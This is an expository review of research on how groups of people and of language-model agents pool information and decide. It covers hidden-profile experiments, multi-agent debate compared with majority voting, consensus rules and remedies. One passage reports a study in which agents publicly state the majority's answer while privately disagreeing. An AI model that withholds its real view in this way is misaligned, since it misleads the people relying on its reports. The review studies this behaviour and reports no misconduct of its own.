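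Weighting votes by confidence makes the error worse. Suppose each fact doubles the odds in favour of its option, and the options start out equally likely. Each agent has four facts for A and two for B, so its odds are 4 to 1 for A and it is 80% confident. A confidence-weighted vote multiplies the three agents' odds and gets 64 to 1, or 98% confidence in A. The ten facts together give odds of 4 to 1 for B. The vote gets this wrong because it counts the four shared facts three times, which makes 12 facts for A against 6 for B. With ten agents of the same kind, the pooled facts would favour B by 20 facts to 4, and all ten agents would still vote for A.

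If the agents know which facts they share, they can correct for this. Let $L_i$ be the log-odds for A on everything agent i knows, and let S be the log-odds for A on the shared facts alone. The sum of the $L_i$ includes S once for each of the n agents, so the team subtracts the extra copies:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i - (n-1)\,S$$

Measured in facts, each agent's lead for A is 2 and the shared lead is 4. The total is 6 − 8 = −2, so B is ahead by two facts. If the agents all know the same two facts for B, the shared lead is 2 and the total is 6 − 4 = 2, so A is ahead by two facts. Both results are correct, so adding the shared lead makes it possible to tell apart two cases that produce the same ballots. The shared lead is hard to calculate, though, because agents in a hidden profile usually don't know which of their facts the others have.

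In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested this correction on a task where agents do know. Three agents estimated the state of a machine. Each read a private sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection result. A program combined the probabilities they reported, using a separate forecast from the inspection alone. For two sizes of Qwen3.5 model, the result matched the exact answer in all 32 patterns of readings.

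No correction works when facts matter only in combination. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen. The reports contain no information about whether the connectors match, although the two facts together settle the question. In a fuller version that added capacities and temperatures, pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying specifications was right in all 60.

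Meyen and colleagues describe their own small hidden profile, about a suspect's guilt, and suggest weighting each piece of evidence instead of each vote. Applied to the ten facts, this gives 6 to 4 for B. But it requires agents to list their evidence for one another, which goes beyond voting, so the question becomes whether they will do that in free discussion.

### Stasser and Titus's experiment

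*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the experiment that started this line of research. Students read about three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

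Some groups received complete profiles. In others, each member read only part of each profile, but the four members together had all of it. Each of these members saw all four of A's bad attributes and only two of its eight good ones. In one version, the partial profiles made B look best to all four members. In another, B looked best to two members and C looked best to the other two. All the students were warned in the instructions that other members might have information they lacked.

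| | Complete profiles | Partial, favouring B | Partial, split between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 18 | 21 | 17 |
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Across the two partial versions, 18% of groups chose A. Discussion failed to recover the missing facts, and slightly fewer members preferred A afterwards than before. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after.

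The groups did little better than a show of hands. In 47 of the 56 groups, one candidate started with the most supporters, and that candidate won in 43 of them. All seven groups that chose A on partial information had at least two members who already preferred A. Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to share information more thoroughly and discover A more often, but they didn't.

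Stasser and Titus point out that A was the best candidate only in the sense that the pooled profiles favoured A. Nobody could prove that a group had chosen wrongly, which may have made it harder for a member to persuade the others.

Later studies confirm the pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups with unshared facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better on every kind of task it examined. But groups in that analysis that talked more tended to share less of what only one member knew, according to a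 summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What groups talk about* (2009).

### Why unshared facts go unmentioned

Stasser and Titus explain their result with two biases in what people bring up. One is that a fact everybody knows is more likely to come up, because more people can mention it. In the ten-fact example, suppose each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact it knows. A fact that all three agents know then comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows, 30% of the time. On average, the team hears 2.6 of the four facts for A and 1.8 of the six for B, so A seems to be ahead.

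An agent that tracks which facts it already has can ignore repeats, but it still has to hear enough new ones. Agent 1 already knows four facts for A and two for B, so it needs to hear at least three of the other agents' four facts for B before it prefers B. With a 30% chance of hearing each one, it hears at least three only 8% of the time.

The other bias comes from early preferences. People more easily remember facts that fit their view, and they feel expected to argue for the option they prefer. All three agents start out preferring A, and all the unshared facts count against A. If the bias makes each agent half as likely to mention those facts, agent 1 hears enough of them to change its mind only about 1% of the time.

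The students' memories fit this account. Before and after the discussion, they wrote down everything they could recall about the candidates. In the groups with partial profiles, members remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, but no more of the bad ones. They had read most of these good points before the discussion.

The facts that do come up may also get the wrong weight. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests that people fail to discount repetition, so a shared fact counts for more each time somebody mentions it. The confidence-weighted vote has the same flaw. In groups of people, facts that more members hold also carry more weight in the decision. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model, which gave more weight to facts labeled as held by more agents.

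Of these failures, not discussing unshared facts appears to matter most. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### Language-model groups on hidden profiles

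*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether software agents, which don't worry about seeming rude or forget what they read a minute ago, do better than people. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 hidden-profile tasks, most of them for groups of four. In one, the agents choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know the same seven facts, which make North Hill look like a poor choice, and each knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these two facts rule out West City, but neither does alone.

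Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, all of them older than the best models of late 2026. They compared each agent's answers before and after discussion with the answer of a single agent that had all the facts.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
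| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Discussion closed 59% of the gap between partial and full information for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 54% for the groups of people and 31% for GPT-4.1. It did not help GPT-5-Nano. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone was a poor predictor of how well a group of its copies would share facts.

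The low scores before discussion are partly due to how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept 57 of 200 model-written candidates, selecting those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only one agent's share. A vote before discussion is therefore almost certain to fail on these tasks. HiddenBench measures how much discussion recovers when voting fails, but not how often real teams face such cases.

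Larger groups did worse, with GPT-4.1's average accuracy falling from 51% in groups of three to 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. The decline wasn't steady, and every group size other than four was tested on only five to seven tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds up to 15 and fell at 20, but these scores come from three tasks and their error ranges overlap.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied teams in which only some agents had enough evidence to find the answer alone. Their model of the discussion starts from the worst case, in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. When it does, it also adopts that answer in private with probability a. If it speaks up instead, the disagreement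 leads agents to reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this moves them from wrong to right than the other way. The minority grows if (1−c)γ is greater than ca, or

$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less than 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by asking each agent for both a private and a public answer. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its own threshold, the less it gained from discussion compared with a majority vote taken beforehand. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less dissent, but they often adopted the majority's answer in private too, and switching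 their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. These models also shared evidence for their own answer and withheld evidence against it, much like Stasser and Titus's students. The agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per turn, so free argument might bring out more evidence.

In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest discussion raised the share of groups with a majority for the truth by 10.8 percentage points, but 99 of 360 runs still ended without such a majority, usually because the agents reached no consensus. When some of the evidence was false, 309 of 360 runs failed.

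The advantage of discussion also depends on the evidence being spread out. On six benchmarks where every agent saw the whole question, *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compared debate and two other ways of organizing a group with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation. None of the three beat the vote. But on a task whose answer was scattered over a collection of documents too large for any one agent to read, agents that divided up the reading did better than the vote.

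### Remedies and how well they worked

Li and colleagues tried several changes on 18 of their tasks, with groups of four.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent lists all its facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

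The agents could reach the right answer once they had all the facts, so most failures came from facts nobody mentioned. Having each agent list everything it knows works well when each has a dozen short facts, but it would be less practical if each had a thousand pages of records.

The two-round exchange requires less of the agents. In each round, every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The instructions don't mention that agents hold different facts. A third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, rose from 4.3% to 74.3% with this method.

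Asking agents for a reason against the leading option probably matters a lot. In the ten-fact example, an agent that shares its best evidence for A repeats what the others already know. But its only reasons against A are its two unshared facts for B. If each agent shares one in the first round and the other in the second, the group hears all six and votes for B.

Prompting agents to share everything they know helped much less. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 47%, and telling the agents that their information might differ raised it to 37%. Scores on three tasks are only a rough guide, since in free discussion Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9% on three tasks but 17.3% on the 18 tasks.

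Appointing a dissenter had mixed effects. Instructing one agent to disagree raised a GPT-4.1 group's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but cut a Gemini-2.5-Flash group's from 89% to 31%. The Gemini agents were already sharing facts well on those tasks. Among people, *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal friction, which might make the decisions harder to carry out.

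Sometimes an agent can't tell that it has the decisive fact until another agent asks. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent knew an error code and another had a manual with up to 64 entries, but they could send only about 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual had to write without knowing the code, the team was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent sent the code first, the team was right in all 100. The benefit disappeared when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit into one message. Asking also didn't help a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, which left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

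Software can give human groups similar help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people use a text chat to choose one of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, all three members knew the same four attributes, and each member also knew two that the others did not. Each member's information favored a different candidate, so a vote without discussion would have ended in a tie.

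In two thirds of the groups, a language model that didn't know the right answer watched the chat. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, and argued for another candidate when agreement seemed to come too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without the model. Whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member made no difference to accuracy.

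The gain may not have come mainly from unshared facts. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the right candidate. Groups with a shared facilitator averaged 2.3, and groups whose members had private facilitators averaged 1.9, which wasn't a significant increase. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* reports that an earlier facilitator also got people to share more without improving their decisions. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members picked the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate. Some of them may have had a majority for the right candidate anyway and needed help only to persuade the last member.

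## Does discussion correct errors or spread them?

In a hidden profile, discussion can give agents facts they lacked. When every agent has read the same file, discussion can offer only reasoning. Mistakes should then disappear as the agents talk if sound arguments persuade more than faulty ones, but otherwise a mistake can spread as easily as a correction. Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate, in which language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Two mathematical models of this procedure give opposite results on whether it beats a vote.

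### Agents that count one another's answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, represent an agent's belief as a list of weights, one for each option. The agent picks each option with a probability equal to that option's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an option's weight for every agent that chose the option, including itself. This update does not depend on the reasons agents give.

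Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right option and 2 on the wrong one, so each answers correctly 60% of the time. Their beliefs after one round depend on how many happened to answer correctly.

| Correct answers out of five | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New belief in the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3, 7 | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4, 6 | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5, 5 | 50% |
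| 3 | 34.6% | 6, 4 | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7, 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 8, 2 | 80% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the beliefs in the last column average exactly 60%. On average, three of the five answers are correct, which adds 3 to the right option and 2 to the wrong one and keeps their ratio the same. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round if an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from. This makes the belief a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can still go well or badly. If four of the five agents start with the wrong answer, everyone's belief in the right one falls to 40% and, on average, stays there in later rounds.

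Debate in this model leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged on average, but it makes a vote less accurate. The majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time if they vote on their first answers, 66.7% after one round of debate, and 66.2% after two. During debate, all five update on the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and a majority vote corrects fewer individual errors.

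### Agents that weigh one another's reasons

In the model of Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, agents also learn from the content of an answer. A question has several possible interpretations, one of them right, and a given response is more probable under some interpretations than under others. Agents update by Bayes' rule on every response they read. With only two interpretations, the rule is

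$$\text{new odds of the right one} = \text{old odds} \times \prod_{j} \frac{P(\text{response } j \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{response } j \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose an agent again starts with 60% confidence in the right answer, or odds of 1.5, and reads five responses. Four give the wrong answer with ordinary reasoning, and each is 1.5 times as probable under the wrong interpretation. The fifth gives the right answer with a full derivation, and is 20 times as probable under the right interpretation. The new odds are 1.5 × 20 / 1.5⁴ = 5.9, so the agent's confidence rises to 86%. An agent that only counted the answers would have dropped to 40%.

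Hu and colleagues prove two theorems about responses that fit the right interpretation better than any other interpretation. The first is that agents are more accurate in the next round after reading a round with at least one such response than after reading a round with none. The second is that debate beats a majority vote on the first answers, provided that at least one agent starts with such a response.

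The first theorem is too strong as stated, because a correct response can fit the right interpretation best and still not be clear enough to outweigh the wrong ones. If the fifth response above were only 1.5 times as probable under the right interpretation as under the wrong one, the agent's odds would fall to 0.44 and its confidence to 31%. Five incorrect responses that each favoured the wrong interpretation by only 1% would leave its confidence at 59%. Hu and colleagues also assume that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and they acknowledge that this would not hold for agents that copy one another or share strong biases.

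The models differ on whether right answers persuade more than wrong ones. In the counting model, right and wrong answers influence other agents equally. In the Bayesian model, a right answer can come with reasoning that makes it more persuasive. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two are compatible because the counting model describes debates in which no agent has a convincing answer, while the Bayesian model describes debates in which at least one does.

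Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, put both cases into one formula. They start from the counting model and let each agent add some weight of its own after criticizing the answers it has read. Let S be the agent's total weight before the round, n the number of answers it reads, w the weight it gives each answer and m the weight it adds from its own criticism. The expected change in its belief in the right option is

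$$\frac{\delta}{S+m+wn}$$

Here δ is the amount of m that goes to the right option, minus the amount that would go there if the agent split m according to its current belief. For example, the agent with weights of 3 and 2 has a 60% belief in the right option. It reads five answers with w = 1 and adds 2 units of its own, of which 1.2 would go to the right option if it split them by that belief. If good criticism leads it to give the right option 1.6 units instead, δ is 0.4 and the belief rises to 63.3%. If it falls for bad arguments and gives the right option only 0.8, the belief drops to 56.7%. Debate therefore corrects errors when agents are better at judging arguments than at answering the question, and spreads errors when they are worse. Because S grows every round, the same δ of 0.4 adds 3.3 percentage points in the first round but only 2.1 in the second.

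### Debate against a vote on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested five agents running on the same model. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judging which of two replies people prefer. There were three debate formats, in which each agent read all the others' answers, each read only some of them, or a central agent combined the answers. Each format ran for two, three or five rounds, making nine versions of debate. For comparison, the agents also voted on their first answers without debating.

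| Model and benchmarks | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, all seven | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

For Llama, voting beat all nine versions of debate on five of the seven benchmarks. For Qwen, it did so on only two, arithmetic and school mathematics. Voting's average lead for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time. Without that benchmark, the best version of debate is level with voting. The comparison slightly favours debate, because the best of the nine versions was chosen after the results were known.

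The arithmetic result shows that debate can make a team much less accurate. When all five Qwen agents read one another's answers, the team's accuracy was 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. On at least 23% of the problems, a vote on the agents' first answers would have been right, but the team's answer after debate was wrong. Voting works very well on arithmetic because agents that make mistakes rarely get the same wrong total. If two agents get the right total and the other three get different wrong ones, the right total wins. In a debate, an agent can adopt another agent's wrong total, so that two wrong answers match.

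Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed from round to round, as their model predicts. The team's accuracy fell anyway, because debate removed the independence that the jury theorem relies on.

Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate 94.0%, and the two tied at 86.7% on a common-sense benchmark. Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. Voting then beat debate on school mathematics, 93.7% to 89.0%, but the best debate beat voting on medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%. All these agents ran on the same model, so the results do not show how a team of different models would perform.

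### Harder questions and stronger models

Hu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and concluded in favour of debate. Seven copies of a model judged answers, for example which of two replies better follows an instruction, and debated for up to ten rounds. Debate beat a majority vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard errors, which are usually between two and four points.

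Their results depend heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of those tested, debate won on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lost on a set of reasoning problems, where accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.0%. This would make sense if stronger models can tell good arguments from bad ones and weaker models can't. However, on competition mathematics, Yoa and colleagues found that the same Gemini model was much less accurate when voting after a debate than when voting without one. The type of question may matter as much as the model. Judging which of two replies is better depends on noticing a flaw that somebody can point out, whereas mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, which favours an independent vote.

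Whether debate helps also depends on how hard the questions are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had five agents debate for five rounds on eight benchmarks. Debate did worse than a vote on five of them with Qwen2.5-7B and on six with Llama-3.1-8B. It did better with both models on formal logic and on a set of graduate-level science questions, which were among the hardest. Across 62 sets of questions, agents gave more varied answers on harder sets, and debate gained more there. On easy questions the first majority is nearly always right, so debate has few errors to correct and can turn right answers into wrong ones.

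Debate looks better when studies compare it only with a single agent's first answer. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, a 2025 study of cultural judgements, two different models exchanged feedback once. The debating models beat the same models working alone in 19 of 21 settings, by an average of 7 points. Against a model that reconsidered its own answer, they won in only nine of the 21. Some of the gain from debate may therefore come from having a second try rather than from the other model's feedback.

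Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied panels of three agents that share a model and check whether a document supports a claim. Across six benchmarks, the panels ranged from 8.5 points more accurate than a single agent to 4.4 points less accurate, with two reliable gains, one reliable loss and three unclear results. The single agent ran on a different variant of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of debate. Ji also found that second-round arguments added little that was new. The panels' accuracy changed largely because they became more or less willing to call a claim supported. Greater willingness can help on a benchmark where the agents were too strict before and hurt on one where they weren't.

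### Ending a discussion by vote or by consensus

A team that discusses a question needs a rule for ending the discussion. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that researchers usually settle debates by voting, which they choose by convention rather than by systematic comparison with the alternatives.

*Voting or Consensus?* is one of the few studies to compare voting with consensus. Three agents running on Llama 3 took on expert roles and discussed a question under one of seven rules. Under the three consensus rules, discussion ended once more than half, two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, agents cast plurality, ranked or approval ballots, or divided 25 points among the proposed solutions.

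Teams that voted in this experiment could do so only after the third round of discussion. They took 3.38 rounds on average to reach a decision, compared with 1.42 under the consensus rules. The study therefore compares two ways of ending discussions that also differed in length, and can't show whether voting is better than talking.

Consensus beat the average voting rule by a fairly steady 1.3 to 4.9 points on the three knowledge benchmarks. Voting's advantage on reasoning questions ranged from only 0.2 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 26.4 on a set of murder mysteries. The murder-mystery gap seems to come from the small model failing to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. The gap disappeared with the larger Llama 3 70B, which didn't have this problem. On reading comprehension, voting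 did better when the passage contained the answer, and consensus did better when the right response was to say that it didn't.

Ranked ballots gave no clear benefit. Ranking beat a single vote on two of the six benchmarks and lost on four, and the results varied by several points between runs. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents tended to approve every option, leaving a tie.

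Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, compared two ways of ending a discussion, using legal questions from a Japanese benchmark. The agents read an article of law and decide whether a statement follows from it. For example, one article lets a guardian cancel contracts made by an adult ward, except for daily necessities, so the statement that the guardian may cancel the ward's purchase of daily necessities is false. Three agents with different expert roles either talked until they agreed or talked for about three rounds and then ranked the proposed solutions. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions, 264 in all.

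| Model | Best single-agent prompt | Vote of three answers, no debate | Debate, then consensus | Debate, then ranked vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models, and worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to stronger models finding real mistakes in one another's arguments, while weaker models agree too easily and voting keeps at least some of their judgements independent. Four models are limited evidence for this pattern, and the gap for Qwen3-8B is only about six questions.

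Whether debate helped depended more on the model than on the rule for ending the discussion. Debate improved Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-8B under either rule, but it made Llama3.1-8B worse under both, and Qwen3-32B did slightly better without any debate. The vote without debate is a weak baseline here, because Nguyen and colleagues sampled the three answers at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, which leaves a vote little chance to correct errors.

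Longer discussions did not help in either study. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell as the number of rounds rose from one to five, while adding agents raised it slightly. *Voting or Consensus?* found the same pattern on StrategyQA, with up to ten rounds and ten agents.

### When agents give way

Agents may drop a right answer because another agent has given them a reason to, or only because others disagree. Fan and colleagues counted the cases where debate turned a right answer into a wrong one, but these counts can't distinguish between the two causes.

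Several results suggest that agents defer to what the team has already said. In *Voting or Consensus?*, the agents mostly polished the first agent's draft and seldom proposed a solution from their own expertise. When the researchers gave agents the option to challenge a final answer, the agents challenged 75% of the answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, so they could often spot a mistake. But they challenged the team's own answers less often when they could read the discussion behind them, and on StrategyQA the challenge rate fell by 60%. Letting agents challenge the team's answer did not improve results overall, and it made some answers to the reasoning questions worse.

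Hu and colleagues counted how many of their seven agents were right after each round on one benchmark. The counts varied widely after the first round, but by the second, nearly every team had either seven correct agents or none. Teams that started with a wrong majority were therefore likely to end up unanimously wrong, and a manager who took unanimity as a sign of confidence would be misled.

Deferring to the majority can also help. In the arithmetic debates, the majority started out right and a few agents' mistakes spread. Choi and colleagues tried two rules that made agents conform more. Under the first, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority's. Under the second, an agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. After five rounds, the first rule raised Qwen's arithmetic accuracy from 67% to 89%. Average accuracy over all seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 75.2%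 with the first rule and to 75.8% with the second. Both averages are below the 76.9% from voting at the start, so the rules mainly prevented harm from the debate.

Choi and colleagues also fixed each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, to see how much debate could gain if agents never dropped a right answer. Average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, six points higher than the vote. No real team could do this without knowing the answers, and the figure is probably too high because an agent that guesses right once by luck is counted as correct from then on. But the result suggests that agents often reach the right answer and then abandon it.

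The newest models may have the opposite problem and rarely change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates between two or three agents on 50 questions about political and social opinions. The models included three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, along with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, Qian told the agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But the tone hardly affected what they chose, and at the end of the debate they held their first option in 92% to 97% of cases.

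For the two models whose probabilities Qian could read, the probability of an agent's chosen option stayed close to 1 even after a colleague objected. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, usually went from agreeing completely with its earlier reasoning to agreeing mostly, but it kept its conclusion. When agents reported strong agreement with a colleague's mild objection, however, they switched every time in pairs from the same model or family and 55% of the time in mixed pairs.

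Opinion questions have no right answer, so this experiment can't show whether the agents were too stubborn. Models that rarely change their minds would keep right answers under pressure, but they would also keep wrong ones. If the agents are just as stubborn on factual questions, a debate between them would add little to a vote. But they may be more willing to change their answers when someone can prove them wrong.

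### Repairing the debate

The two mathematical models suggest two fixes. A team can make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, or it can give right answers more influence than wrong ones.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, having every agent write its own draft before reading any others raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. The largest gain, 7.4 points, came from a stricter version in which agents never talk and see only one another's solutions from the previous round. Both methods also made the final answers less alike. Telling agents to be more critical gave no reliable gain, and letting them share reasoning but not conclusions lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

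Zhu and colleagues increase variety more directly. They sample ten answers and start the debate with the five that differ most from one another. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the method discards information about how common each answer was. If six of the ten answers are A and the other four are B, C, D and E, the debate starts with one of each, and A's majority is lost. Whether the method helps therefore depends on how well the agents judge arguments. On its own, it beat a vote among five answers on six of the eight benchmarks with Qwen and five with Llama. A vote among all ten would have been a fairer comparison.

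Their other fix gives confident answers more weight. In the earlier example, where the agents have weights of 3 and 2, suppose each right answer adds 1.2 instead of 1, and each wrong answer adds 0.8. The expected belief in the right option then rises from 60% to 64.3% in one round. If wrong answers came with more confidence, so that they added 1.2 and right answers added 0.8, it would fall to 55.6%. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief rises whenever more confident answers are more likely to be right. That condition is hard to meet, since Ji found that the agents' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

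Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models to meet it. The agents scored their confidence from 0 to 10 and earned rewards for giving high scores to right answers and low scores to wrong ones. They also earned rewards for reaching the right answer after reading the other agents' answers and scores. Combined with the varied starting answers, this debate beat the majority vote on all eight benchmarks with both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. A version that trained agents to combine answers without the confidence rewards did worse in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so the confidence signal seems to help beyond the effect of extra training. But the results don't include a vote among copies of the newly trained model, so some of the gain over voting may come from better first answers.

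Liu and colleagues do include that comparison. They trained a model by showing it two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem and rewarding it for reaching the right answer after reading both. Five copies of the trained model then voted on their first answers, and voted again after one round of debate. The figures are averages over four sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

| Model | Usual training: vote, then after debate | With practice on conflicting solutions: vote, then after debate |
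|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8%, 33.6% | 34.1%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8%, 52.9% | 54.2%, 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2%, 53.6% | 56.7%, 61.6% |

With the usual training, debate made almost no difference. With the new training, the vote itself improved, and debate added another 1.7 to 4.9 points. This is the clearest evidence that debate can correct errors when all agents have the same information. It also fits the formula, in which debate helps only if criticism favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does. The gains were much smaller on the easiest of the four sets, where debate still lowered the middle model's score by 1.1 points. Some of the other sets contain only a few dozen problems.

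Even after this training, debate was less accurate than a large vote. Liu and colleagues sampled independent answers from the trained Qwen3-8B, 32 for each competition problem and four for each problem in the easiest set. The majority answer was right 65.0% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the five debaters.

### Human groups

People also influence one another, and the results depend on whether they exchange answers or reasons. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. The students sat in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Some saw none of the others' answers, some saw the group's average after each round, and some saw everyone's estimates. The experimenters paid them for accuracy, so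 they had no reason to agree out of politeness.

Students who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The truth was more likely to fall at the edge of the narrower range of answers or outside it, so somebody who consulted the group would have seen more agreement but had less reason to trust the group. The students could not explain their answers to one another, which makes the experiment close to Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which seeing others' answers also made estimates more alike without making them better.

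*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at a live event in Buenos Aires, where 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, and finally gave their own estimates again. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates. Even the average from four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of first estimates.

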